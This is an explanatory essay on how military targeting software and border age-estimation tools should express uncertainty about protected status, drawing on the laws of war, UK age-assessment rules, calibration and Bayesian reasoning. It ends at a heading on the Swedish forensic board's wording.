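# How decision-support systems should represent and communicate doubt about protected status

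## Protected status and the systems that estimate it

Protected status is a legal standing that forbids or requires certain treatment. Civilians, children and hospitals have it. Soldiers may not target a civilian, for example, and officials may not house an unaccompanied child as they would an adult. Armed forces, border agencies and online services now use, or plan to use, software that estimates who or what has protected status. Much of this software is decision support, which provides information or recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. That person has to act on an estimate that may be wrong, often without knowing how wrong it is likely to be.

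Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story from a group that records civilian harm in war, follows an analyst watching a disused community centre in enemy territory. A phone enters the area. Software matches its SIM card to a 30-year-old man called Christo, and a scoring system that searches call records, social media and camera footage rates his likelihood of belonging to the opposing army at 7 out of 10. The system marks anyone who scores 7 or above as a member. The analyst can view the reasons for the score: two Facebook posts that might endorse the opposing army, six calls in two weeks to its members, and three trips near one of its bases. The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating. Christo is fictional, but Airwars says advanced militaries already use the technology in the story.

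The other case is set in the near future. A girl lands on the English coast in a small boat, without papers, and tells an immigration officer that she is 16. The officer thinks she looks older and photographs her, and the screen gives her age as 19. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide from the UK's interior ministry, describes tests of this technology throughout 2026 and a plan to start using it at the border in 2027. Its example of an output is "this person is estimated to be 19 years old".

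Neither screen shows the fact that determines protection under the law. For the girl, that fact is her date of birth, and nobody at the port has a record of it. The Home Office notes that some people do not know their own age, some adults claim to be children to gain protection, and some children claim to be adults to stay with their friends. For Christo, the fact is whether he belongs to a fighting force or takes part in the fighting. No camera records this directly, but cameras and phone networks record things that tend to go with it. Later in Airwars' story, drone software identifies four "military-aged males" by their size and gait as they load crates onto trucks. Civilian warehouse workers could fit the same description.

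Age and civilian status also change differently over time. A child becomes an adult once, on a fixed day, so there is a correct answer even if nobody knows it. A civilian can lose protection by joining the fighting and regain it by leaving, and a school can become an arms store within a week. An estimate of civilian status or a building's use can therefore be wrong by the time somebody acts on it, even if it was correct when the software made it.

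### Two errors

Wrongful exclusion means treating a protected person or object as unprotected, and wrongful inclusion means the reverse. The usual statistical terms, false positive and false negative, are poor substitutes because their meaning depends on what a system is designed to detect. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, uses "false positive" for a civilian taken for a combatant, and the Home Office uses it for a minor judged to be over 18. But if software searches for hospitals to keep them off a target list, a hospital it misses is a false negative, even though the people inside are in the same danger as the civilian.

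In war, wrongful exclusion from protected status can kill people, and no later review can undo that. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which US forces struck a vehicle that detection software had picked out, killing two men. The survivor says he and the two men were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Wrongful inclusion can also be fatal, because a fighter whom soldiers mistake for a civilian may go on to kill them or the people they are defending.

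If the girl is 16 and the officer classes her as an adult, she may have to share a bedroom with adults she does not know, and she becomes liable to detention and forced removal, according to *Asylum by Algorithm*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Jha (2026) points out in *Classified Before Heard* that the girl also loses safeguards in her asylum case: a responsible adult beside her at interview, a more generous benefit of the doubt when officials weigh her credibility, and attention to forms of persecution that only children suffer. If instead she is 19 and the officer classes her as a child, she may go to a school or a care home, and the risk falls on the children already there.

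British officials regularly make the first of these mistakes without any software. Jha cites an official inspection of 100 initial age decisions from 2023–24. Local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people in that sample whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. That share cannot be applied to all such decisions, because a case probably reaches a local authority when somebody already doubts the first decision. A briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives a broader figure. Of the people whom officers initially deemed adults between July and December 2025, officials later found 17% to be children. This figure is too low if some children never get a second look, since the statistics still count them as adults.

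Shops and websites face both errors at much lower stakes. Since no method gives an exact age, they commonly set a "challenge age" of 25 for products restricted to over-18s and ask anyone who looks younger for proof. This rule produces wrongful inclusions by design, but they do little harm because a 22-year-old can show a driving licence and buy the wine. The girl at the border has no licence to show, which is why the officer photographed her.

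### What the systems take in and put out

An image classifier is software that has learned from labelled pictures to sort new ones into categories. The US military's Project Maven began in 2017 with this task, finding objects in more drone video than analysts could watch. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the current version displays potential targets in live satellite or drone footage inside yellow boxes, and human analysts validate the labels. Such a classifier can recognise a truck by its appearance, but inferring whose truck it is and whether anyone may lawfully attack it requires other evidence.

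Data-fusion systems bring that other evidence together. Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, combines the boxes with material such as radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. CSIS reports that the US command for the Middle East fed it from 179 data sources in 2024. A specialist quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) calls it "essentially an overlay". A user can select a detected object on the map, compare the weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, order a strike and watch the result. A Pentagon spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the system can also search intelligence reports and draft summaries and possible courses of action. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites an official's count of about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September.

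Much of the system's appeal is its speed. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied the army corps that developed it through a series of exercises. The corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting targets both chosen and dismissed. If 20 people shared that work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

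Target-nomination systems propose particular people or objects for attack, and they are where software comes closest to estimating legal status. Blanchard and Bruun describe a method in which a system compares a person's "pattern of life" (movements, contacts, habits) with the patterns of people already under suspicion, and nominates the person if the patterns correlate. Christo's rating is a fictional example. Because the comparison group consists of suspects, if some of them are civilians, the system will learn to find more civilians like them.

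Facial age estimation has simpler inputs. POST describes a process in which a camera captures a face, software converts the image into numbers, and a model trained on faces of known age turns those numbers into an age or an age range. The software does not identify anyone. Instagram, PlayStation and OnlyFans have deployed it, and shops have tried it at self-checkouts. The US standards institute NIST runs a permanent test of such algorithms, open to developers anywhere. One of its test cards, NIST (2026), covers an algorithm from Cognitec, the German company that won the Home Office contract. The card gives the average error in years, the share of people of a given age whose estimate passes a chosen threshold, and the share of images from which the software could produce no estimate. It also shows how much the input can vary. Visa photographs in the test average 69 pixels between the eyes,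 while pictures taken by officers with webcams at US border crossings average 38 and often have poor light and a turned head. The Home Office says that even the best systems miss by about two and a half years on average around the ages of 16 to 18.

In a medical age test, an examiner takes an X-ray of the hand or teeth, or an MRI scan of a joint, compares the growth of the bone or tooth with reference images, and infers an age or a stage of development. Bodies mature at different rates, so this result is also an estimate. The Home Office has dropped its plans for X-rays and scans, having judged that facial estimation would be much quicker and cheaper.

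### Labels, scores, probabilities and years

These systems produce four kinds of output, which are easy to confuse on a screen. A label names a category, such as "truck", "fighter" or "over 18", and does not show how close the call was. A score is a number that ranks cases. Christo's 7 places him above a man with a 5, but it does not show how many men out of a hundred with a 7 really serve in the opposing army. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the expected share, and anyone with enough known cases can check it by counting. The fourth kind is an estimate in years, such as the 19 on the officer's screen. It does not give the chance that the girl is under 18, which depends among other things on how far off the software tends to be on faces like hers.

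Systems usually lose information when they convert one kind of output into another. Once the cut-off at 7 has turned scores into the label "member", a man who scored 7 looks the same as a man who scored 10. Age thresholds have the same effect. With a threshold of 18, a system classifies the girl as an adult if it estimates her age at 19, but with a challenge age of 25, the same estimate leaves the question open.

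The most likely confusion is between a score and a probability, because many classifiers produce scores that also run from 0 to 1. *Probability calibration*, a page in the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains when a score can be read as a probability. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases it scores near 0.8 belong to the category in question. Several common models are not well calibrated, and one reason is that they count the same evidence twice.

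Suppose that 100 of 200 men are fighters and 100 are civilians, and that 80 of the fighters and 40 of the civilians have phoned a known fighter. Of the 120 men who made such a call, 80 are fighters, or 67%. The system then gains a second feature, "appears in a known fighter's network", which comes from the same call records, so it picks out the same 120 men and adds no information. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats every feature as independent evidence, still multiplies the rates for the two features. It gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for fighters and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for civilians, and gives each of the 120 men a score of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.8 for being a fighter. If that were a true probability, 24 of the 120 would be civilians, but the actual number is 40.

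In scikit-learn's demonstration, naive Bayes pushes its values towards 0 and 1 in this way on data with two redundant features. Random forests, which Airwars names among the algorithms that trace links between people, average the results of many decision trees and tend to err in the opposite direction. A few trees that disagree with the rest pull the average away from 0 or 1, so values near those extremes are rare. An analyst who sees only "0.8" cannot tell which kind of model produced it or whether anyone has corrected it.

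### Advice and action

According to Blanchard and Bruun, a decision-support system can indicate relevant information, predict what may happen or recommend an action. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. A warning about doubt can therefore help in decision support, because someone can read it before an attack.

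The boundary between supporting a decision and making it can depend on a setting. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a detected target, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages by itself. Some lawyers think "support" understates what the software does. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue from reports of Israeli practice that such systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and so can narrow the human role in legally significant decisions. Jha similarly objects that calling age estimation at the border "assistive" keeps it outside most of the rules for high-risk AI.

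The Home Office says that officers will always make the decision and will use the software's age estimate only to test their own judgement. This is reasonable if the estimate is independent of the officer's judgement, but it is only partly independent. The officer also considers demeanour, but both judgements rely on the same face. If hardship has aged that face (a possibility that the ministry's internal evaluation raised, according to Lighthouse Reports), it may mislead both the officer and the software. An officer who counts their agreement as two separate reasons makes the same error as a naive Bayes classifier, which treats related pieces of evidence as if they were independent.

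Doubt about whether a girl is under 18 can grow, shrink or disappear at several stages before she is given a room for the night. A legal rule determines whether officials must presume she is a child or an adult while they do not know. The evidence is what she says, her manner and a photograph, which may be poor. Software estimates her age from the photograph, and its designer has chosen whether to display a single number such as 19, a range, or just "over 18". The officer may defer to the estimate or dismiss it. Her case then passes through an organisation, and the official who finds her a room may see only a form marked "adult", with no explanation of how anyone reached that conclusion.

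## What the rules require when status is in doubt

A presumption of protection requires soldiers or officials to treat someone or something as protected while its status is in doubt. An officer who applies it to the girl on the coast must treat her as a child but need not believe she is one, and the presumption does not make it more likely that she is. The rules for war, borders, shops and websites differ in how much doubt triggers the presumption and what evidence overrides it. A designer needs to know both before deciding what a screen should show.

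### Additional Protocol I

The main written rules for war are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50(1), "in case of doubt whether a person is a civilian", soldiers must consider that person a civilian. Article 52(3) covers objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as places of worship, houses and schools. An attacker who doubts whether such a building is making an effective contribution to military action must presume that it is not. Article 57(2) also requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective (a person or object that forces may lawfully attack) and that it has no special protection.

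The presumption for objects is limited in two ways. Nasu and Watts (2023), in the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series on the West Point law blog Articles of War, note that it leaves out transport and communications facilities, because these do not normally serve civilians alone. It also covers only a building's current use. A house can become a military objective because of its location or the enemy's plans to use it, and on their reading the presumption does not settle doubts about either. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, think it self-evident that doubt can rule out attacks on other objects too.

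By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty, according to the online encyclopaedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it without ratifying it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Whether the presumption binds these states depends mostly on customary law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. The United States, however, has been party since 1999 to a protocol on mines that contains the same presumption for objects. Custom also matters in wars against armed groups, for which no treaty contains a general presumption of civilian status. Michael Schmitt, in another post of the West Point series, says that the presumption is customary law and cites a 2004 judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but Nasu and Watts call the question unsettled, partly because so many states have ratified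 the treaty that it is hard to tell whether they act from custom or from treaty duty.

Under Article 45(1) of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Red Cross edition), a captured fighter who claims prisoner-of-war status is presumed to have it until a competent tribunal decides. The drafters changed "presumed" to "considered" in Article 50(1) to avoid confusion with this rule. Nasu and Watts see the change as a deliberate move away from burdens of proof and towards something a soldier could apply under fire. Schmitt and Schauss cite a commentary in which participants in the negotiations wrote that the two words mean the same thing. On either view, no tribunal sits before an attack, so whoever is in doubt about a person's status has to resolve it themselves.

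### How much doubt is too much

Read literally, Article 50(1) protects a person whenever an attacker has any doubt, but hardly any specialists read it that way. Schmitt and Schauss argue that banning attacks whenever there is any doubt would contradict decades of state practice. *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (Radončić and Stanley-Ryan, 2025) favors a robust presumption, but it too reports general agreement that an attacker does not need "absolute conviction". Specialists also agree that speculation alone never justifies an attack.

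States and courts have tried several formulas for how much doubt rules out an attack. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the duty to protect the commander's own troops. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked in 2003 whether it was reasonable, given the information the attacker had, to believe that the target was a combatant. An expert manual on air and missile warfare bars an attack when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in the same position hold back. This last formula is nearly circular, because it defines too much doubt as the amount that would stop a reasonable person, but a court can still examine what the attacker knew and what a competent colleague would have done with that information.

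The formulas can lead to different answers about the same man. Suppose the analyst in Airwars' story thinks Christo probably belongs to the opposing army but can imagine innocent reasons for his six phone calls. Under the literal reading, the analyst is not allowed to approve an attack. Under the British formula, the answer depends on whether those innocent reasons amount to "substantial" doubt. Under the tribunal's test, it depends on what else the analyst knows and could find out in the time available.

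Schmitt and Schauss argue that the tolerable amount of doubt has no fixed threshold but rises with the value of the target and falls with the harm a mistake would do. They say an attacker should discount the target's value for uncertainty about whether the identification is right, whether the attack will succeed, and whether success will have the desired effect. They express these relations as formulas but warn against applying them mechanically. Norway's military manual similarly tells commanders to weigh the remaining doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

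A sliding standard of this kind gives less protection to a civilian mistaken for a senior commander than to one mistaken for a clerk, although neither has done anything to lose it. The argument for accepting this uncomfortable result is that sparing a real commander can also lead to deaths, including civilian deaths. Adil Haque, a legal scholar whose proposal Schmitt and Schauss describe, accepts some sliding but sets a minimum. An attacker must always reasonably believe that the person is a combatant, which requires evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence for civilian status and is solid enough to support any belief at all. A reasonable belief might suffice for attacking an insurgent leader, while attacking someone with minor administrative duties might require near-certainty.

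Geoffrey Corn, another scholar in their survey, borrows standards from American law on police searches. Attacking soldiers and military equipment in a conventional war would require only "reasonable suspicion". Attacking objects that normally serve civilians would require "probable cause", and attacking civilians who seem to be taking part in the fighting would require a preponderance of the evidence. Unconventional targets far from active fighting would require clear and convincing proof. Because the kind of target and the setting determine the standard in advance, two commanders facing similar cases should at least start with the same standard.

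### The American manual changes sides

Until 2023 the US Defense Department rejected the presumption of civilian status. Its *Law of War Manual*, first issued in 2015, said that customary law contained no such presumption, that one would require more certainty than is possible in war, and that fighters would exploit it by hiding among civilians. Schmitt and two colleagues called the denial "clearly mistaken" in 2016. In March 2022 the department's General Counsel, Caroline Krass, promised a congressional committee a review, and the new text appeared in July 2023.

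Under the revised DoD Law of War Manual, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. If there is no information about a person either way, the commander must presume that the person is a civilian. But the department also allows commanders who "have some doubt" to attack if they decide in good faith on the information available, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and meet their other duties to reduce the risk to civilians. What counts as reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces, and the military advantage. Krass wrote in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that commanders can still act "at the speed of relevance".

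The answer depends on the word "indicates", but the department did not specify how strong an indication must be. Christo's two Facebook posts are some indication. To decide whether they are enough, a commander has to go back to good faith and reasonableness, and a footnote in the manual warns against importing the rules of evidence that courts use.

Nasu and Watts think the revision goes too far because the treaty rule applies only when an attacker is in doubt, whereas the American presumption applies from the outset and requires soldiers to treat everything around them as civilian until they have information to the contrary. They fear that soldiers will hesitate in combat, and they ask whether a soldier may even aim or measure the range before overcoming the presumption. Defenders of the revision say it merely describes existing American practice. Brian Cox, writing in the same series, disputes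 this and reports that a search of the targeting doctrine they rely on found neither "presume" nor "presumption". Schmitt supports the new text. He concedes that soldiers ask themselves whether a target is lawful, not whether they have "rebutted a presumption", but he hopes training will help.

Critics who want more protection for civilians mostly objected to the old manual, and the revision met their main demand. The phrase "available information" remains a problem. Leins and Durham, also in the West Point series, note that this information increasingly comes from commercial satellites and data companies, and they ask who can check it and who is responsible if someone has tampered with it. A commander could act in complete good faith on corrupted data, so good faith cannot reliably protect civilians unless the duty to verify extends to the sources themselves.

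### When protection depends on conduct

Civilians are protected "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", so they can lose protection without joining an armed group. Under interpretive guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), this covers only acts that are likely to cause a certain level of harm, cause that harm directly, and serve one side of the conflict against the other. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, observes that cameras and sensors can help assess harm and causation, but that the link to one side depends heavily on what the person intends. Video of a man digging beside a road, for example, may not show whether he is planting a bomb or mending a drain.

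Lawyers disagree about whether the presumption covers this kind of doubt. The ICRC applies it to both status and conduct. The *Tallinn Manual*, on cyber operations, records that its experts were split. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan report that Schmitt has argued for the opposite presumption, under which an attacker may assume participation if a civilian's conduct leaves room for doubt, because the civilian chose to behave that way. Nils Melzer, defending the ICRC's view, replies that people often arouse suspicion without choosing to, for instance by driving towards a checkpoint. His reply is especially strong when the suspicion comes from software. Christo did not choose to resemble a pattern in a database, and could not have known which of his phone calls would count against him.

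The rules on attacking members of armed groups are also disputed. The ICRC holds that a member is open to attack at any time only if his continuous function involves combat. Schmitt and Schauss, like many states and commentators, regard every member as targetable except medical and religious personnel. A membership score, such as Christo's 7, is relevant to their test but does not show whether a member has a combat function, since a cook and a sniper may make the same phone calls.

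Vestner expects software to push armies towards using observable behaviour as a proxy for intent. Officials would define in advance which patterns of behaviour amount to participation in hostilities, as the United States did in "signature strikes" on people whose identities it did not know. Such definitions would make decisions more uniform, but the hardest legal judgement would fall to whoever wrote them instead of the analyst watching the person.

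### Verification before the analyst sees a name

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) argues that the duty to verify applies to every stage at which a civilian can end up on a target list. Somebody decides which class of people the law allows forces to attack, and somebody chooses the method for sorting individuals into that class and the features it will use. Software and an operator then classify a particular person, and a force has to find that person and confirm their identity. A mistake at any stage can kill a civilian even if every other stage goes well. In the Kosovo war, NATO aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for another building, so careful legal reasoning about the intended target did not protect the people in the embassy.

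Most of the software's features are what Wolf calls proxies. They tend to accompany whatever makes someone a lawful target, but do not themselves make anyone a lawful target. A uniform is a very good proxy for membership of an army. Designers combine many poor proxies, such as changing phones often, because each is weak evidence alone. In Wolf's illustration, someone who shows all ten of a system's features has a 90% probability of belonging to the target class. With nine features, the probability falls to 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing. The designers therefore need to measure how often the combination picks out civilians. Wolf treats that measurement as itself a precaution, because nobody can judge the other precautions without it.

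His running example is Lavender, an Israeli system that, according to a disputed report in *+972 Magazine*, gave most residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. Anyone above a cut-off became a proposed target, and an operator then checked only that the person was male. This check can catch a woman flagged by mistake, but it cannot catch the error that matters most, a civilian man with a high score.

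The duty to do "everything feasible" requires less than everything possible. Wolf considers a precaution feasible when the number of civilians it spares outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay or missed targets. For example, a slower version of a system might halve its mistakes. If 20% of the system's proposed targets are civilians, the change prevents ten mistakes per hundred proposals. If 1% are civilians, it prevents one mistake per two hundred proposals, and a commander has a stronger argument for doing without it. An army that has never measured its error rate cannot use this reasoning to justify either adopting or rejecting the slower version.

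### Children at the border, in shops and online

If the girl on the coast has no papers and says she is a child, British Home Office guidance tells officers to treat her as one unless two of them independently conclude that her appearance and demeanour "very strongly" suggest that she is "significantly over 18". If they do not, she goes to a local authority as a child, and its social workers can make a fuller assessment. An estimate of 19 would not meet this test on its own, because 19 is only slightly over 18.

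Facial age estimation makes it harder for the two officers to judge age "independently", as the rule requires. If both see the same estimate before deciding, the second opinion adds less than it should under the rule. To avoid this, each officer could record a judgement before either sees the estimate.

In 2019, the Court of Appeal held in the case of BF, an Eritrean asylum seeker, that the rule's phrase "significantly over 18" gave officers too little guidance about the margin for error. The Home Office then replaced the phrase with a threshold of appearing to be 25 or over. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2021, finding the original wording lawful, and the Home Office restored it in 2022. That wording gives officers more freedom in hard cases than a fixed age does, but it also makes it harder to show that an officer who classed a 17-year-old as an adult broke the rule.

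Shops have kept 25 as their usual challenge age, which means they ask for proof of age from anyone who looks younger than that. Scottish licensing law makes 25 the minimum challenge age for alcohol sales, while the standard licence condition in England and Wales sets the minimum at 18 and lets the seller choose a higher age. The protection provided by the seven-year margin above the legal age depends on how much cashiers or cameras tend to misjudge customers' ages.

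Online services can apply a similar default without first asking users for anything. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building towards age prediction* that ChatGPT would use its under-18 settings whenever the company was not confident of a user's age or had incomplete information. Adults could then prove their age to remove the restrictions. Under this policy, missing information counts in favour of protection, as it does in the revised American manual.

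How much these defaults matter in practice depends on how a person can correct a wrong one. An adult shopper can do it in seconds by showing proof of age. The girl has no papers, but she can speak for herself, and if officers class her as an adult, a lawyer may later challenge the decision. Christo does not know that anyone doubts his status, so the attacker has to look for any evidence that might clear him. This makes the duty to verify more important in war than in the other settings.

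### Can a legal standard be a number?

Unlike a shop's challenge age, the standards for war are not stated as numbers. Vestner thinks software will make it necessary to express them as probabilities, because a machine that sorts people needs a cut-off. An army must therefore decide what level of certainty counts as the absence of doubt. He gives 80% as an example and allows for different thresholds in different situations, but argues that none may be below 50%, because the doubt would then exceed the certainty.

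Even this minimum can be disputed from both sides. Corn would allow an attack on enemy soldiers on reasonable suspicion and on a house on probable cause, both of which American courts treat as less than "more likely than not". But 50% looks far too low for a treaty rule that begins "in case of doubt". If the estimates are well calibrated, nearly half the people given a 51% probability of being combatants are civilians, as are one in five of those given 80%.

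Anyone who writes down a threshold must also specify what it measures. Wolf defines the rate of false positives as the rate at which a system classifies people outside the target class as targets. In one of his examples, however, he converts a 99% probability that a selected person is a target into a false-positive rate of one in a hundred. There, the term means the share of selected people who are not targets. If a system screens 10,000 civilians and 100 fighters, and selects all the fighters along with 100 civilians, it has wrongly selected 1% of the civilians, but 50% of the people it selected are civilians. A rule that capped "false positives" at 1% would permit this system under Wolf's definition but prohibit it under the meaning in his example.

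A probability also does not show how thoroughly anyone has investigated. An analyst might reach 80% after a brief look at phone records, or after a week of surveillance that left a few questions open. Article 57(2) treats these cases differently because the attacker may still have feasible checks to make in the first case. Haque's proposal accounts for this difference by requiring evidence that is both favourable and substantial enough to form a belief on.

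There is still a good case for numbers. A written threshold lets two commanders treat the same evidence in the same way, and lets an investigator check afterwards whether they did. It also exposes trade-offs that vague words hide. In Wolf's example, the 99% probability applies to people who show every feature of a profile, but only half of the real targets show them all. A commander who lowers the requirement to 90% of the features will find more fighters but also select more civilians. Wolf wants commanders to quantify both effects before choosing.

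The case against numbers rests on how people use them. Jessica Dorsey traces the American military's reliance on metrics to the Vietnam War. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, Dorsey (2025) warns that computational models can displace the contextual judgement that the law requires and make weak decisions look precise. One of her examples is the casualty cut-off value, which the United States introduced in 2011. If planners expected a strike to kill more civilians than the cut-off, the commander needed approval from a superior. The number was meant to trigger a review, but Dorsey argues that it also anchored commanders' thinking and made deaths below it seem acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

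Dorsey's main concern is proportionality, the rule that weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage even though the two have no common unit. Her objection is weaker when the question is whether a man belongs to an army, because that is a matter of fact and a probability is a sensible way to express doubt about it. The lesson about cut-off values still applies, since a commander could come to treat 80% as enough to stop deliberating.

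No single probability can stand in for the legal standard, because the standard also depends on the quality of the search, the circumstances and, on some views, the value of the target. But a cut-off still exists when nobody writes it down. Somebody chose 7 for Christo and, if the report is right, somebody chose a cut-off for Lavender. An army that has to have a cut-off can use it as a minimum, below which nobody may nominate a person, and still require a commander to justify every attack above it. It can also give its lawyers the figure and a definition of what it measures. This keeps most of the cut-off's benefit for consistency and audit. Whether commanders would keep exercising judgement above the minimum is an empirical question, and experience with casualty cut-offs gives some reason to worry that they would not.

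### What each rule implies for the output

| Rule | Default while status is in doubt | What displaces the default |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1), persons | Civilian | Evidence on which a reasonable attacker would act; states disagree about how much |
| Article 52(3), houses, schools, places of worship | Not in military use | Evidence of an effective contribution to military action |
| Revised US manual | Protected, even with no information | Available information, weighed in good faith after feasible checks |
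| UK border decision | Child | Two officers independently finding the person "significantly over 18" |
| Challenge age of 25 | Too young to buy | Proof of age, or an appearance of 25 or more |
| ChatGPT's age settings | Under 18 | A confident prediction of adulthood, or proof of age |

In each case the output should address the fact that would displace the default. If the system recognises a building as a school, the presumption applies. To show that it may be displaced, the system would have to report evidence of military use and when somebody last observed that use. For a suspected fighter, the analyst needs to know whether the evidence concerns membership, a combat role or a particular act, and, if it concerns an act, whether the act is still going on. For the girl, an output of "over 18" is not enough, because the officers have to decide whether she is well over 18.

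The defaults also determine how a system should treat missing or balanced evidence. If a system has no information about a man, it should not score him 5 out of 10, which would place him halfway to being a target. It also should not use the same confidence threshold for both labels. If the threshold is 80% for both "civilian" and "fighter", a man with a 60% probability of being a fighter will appear as "unclassified", and an analyst could take that to mean that no rule settles his status. If that probability leaves a reasonable attacker in doubt, the man counts as a civilian under Article 50(1), and the system should label him as one.

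## From evidence to a probability and from a probability to a decision

A 60% probability that a man is a fighter combines the strength of the evidence about him with the base rate, which is the share of protected people among everyone the system screens. How much doubt is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in odds. If 85 of every 100 people who take an age test are adults and 15 are children, the odds that one of them is an adult are 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. These are the prior odds, because they apply before anyone looks at the result. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is for an adult than for a child. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds:

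posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 4/5, or 80%.

The rule follows from counting. Suppose a test returns "adult" for 90% of adults and 30% of children. Because 90% is three times 30%, the ratio of adults to children is three times as high among people with an "adult" result as in the whole group. A result equally common among adults and children has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

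Even strong evidence can leave considerable doubt when the base rate is extreme. The system that screened 10,000 civilians and 100 fighters selected all the fighters and 1% of the civilians, which gave a likelihood ratio of 100. Because the prior odds that a person was a fighter were 1 to 100, the posterior odds for a selected person were only even.

### Sweden's medical age tests

About 35,000 unaccompanied minors applied for asylum in Sweden in the autumn of 2015, many without reliable papers. According to the government inquiry *Granskning av Rättsmedicinalverkets metod för medicinsk åldersbedömning i asylprocessen* (Utredningen om medicinsk åldersbedömning, 2021), ministers told the country's forensic board to start medical age assessments urgently, and it did so in March 2017. The migration agency offers the test to applicants who have not shown that they are probably under 18. Applicants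 may refuse, but those who do so without an acceptable reason risk being classified as adults.

The test has two parts, an X-ray of the lower wisdom teeth and an MRI scan of the growth zone in the thighbone, just above the knee. Two dentists judge the X-ray and two radiologists judge the MRI, each working separately, and a tooth or knee counts as mature only if both specialists agree. For males, one mature body part was enough for an "adult" result.

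Nobody knew the true ages of the 9,280 males in the 2017 figures, so nobody could count the mistakes directly. Mostad and Tamsen (2019), in *Error rates for unvalidated medical age assessment procedures*, estimated them from the test results instead. They took from published studies a range of plausible ages at which teeth and knees mature, combined it with a wide range of possible age profiles for the group, and used simulation to find which combinations could have produced the counts. For example, 1,735 males had a mature knee and immature teeth, while only 348 had mature teeth and an immature knee. Knees must therefore mature before teeth on average, at least as the Swedish specialists read them, although the board had said the opposite.

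An estimated 15% of the males tested were children. The procedure classed 33% of these children as adults and 7% of the adults as children. So 93% of the adults and 33% of the children received an "adult" result, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.93/0.33, or about 2.8. This raises the odds that a person was an adult from 5.7 to 1 before the test to about 16 to 1 after an "adult" result, so roughly 6% of the people with that result were children. If half of those tested had been children, the prior odds would have been even, the same test would have raised them to only 2.8 to 1, and 26% of the people with an "adult" result would have been children.

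Mostad and Tamsen put the share directly at 7%, or 550 of 7,810 people. Their figure is a little higher than the one obtained by multiplying the averages, because simulations with more children also tended to have higher error rates.

A "child" result was much stronger evidence, because 67% of children received it and only 7% of adults did, which made it nearly ten times as probable for a child. Yet about 40% of the people who received it were adults, because the group contained many more adults than children.

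These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% ranges are 1% to 34% for the share of children in the group and 6% to 61% for the share of children classed as adults. If the 93% for adults is right, the likelihood ratio of an "adult" result could be from about 1.5 to 15. The central figure of 6% is reasonable, but nobody has measured it.

### One label for very different cases

The "adult" result also grouped together people with very different evidence of age. Mostad and Tamsen estimate that 1% of males with a mature knee and mature teeth were children, compared with 19% of those with a mature knee and immature teeth and 24% of those with an immature knee and mature teeth. They are confident only that the last two rates lie between 10% and 40%, but even the bottom of that range is well above 1%.

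The difference comes from the rule that one mature body part is enough to class someone as an adult. *Biological evaluation methods to assist in assessing the age of unaccompanied asylum-seeking children* (2023), by the UK's Interim Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee, reports that 25% of males have a mature knee on their 18th birthday and 11% have mature wisdom teeth. If the two develop independently, 3% have both (0.25 × 0.11) and 33% have at least one (1 − 0.75 × 0.89). The Swedish rule would therefore class a third of boys on the eve of their 18th birthday as adults, while a rule that required both signs would class 3% of them as adults. The stricter rule would also class many more young men as children.

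### How the Swedish board worded its doubt

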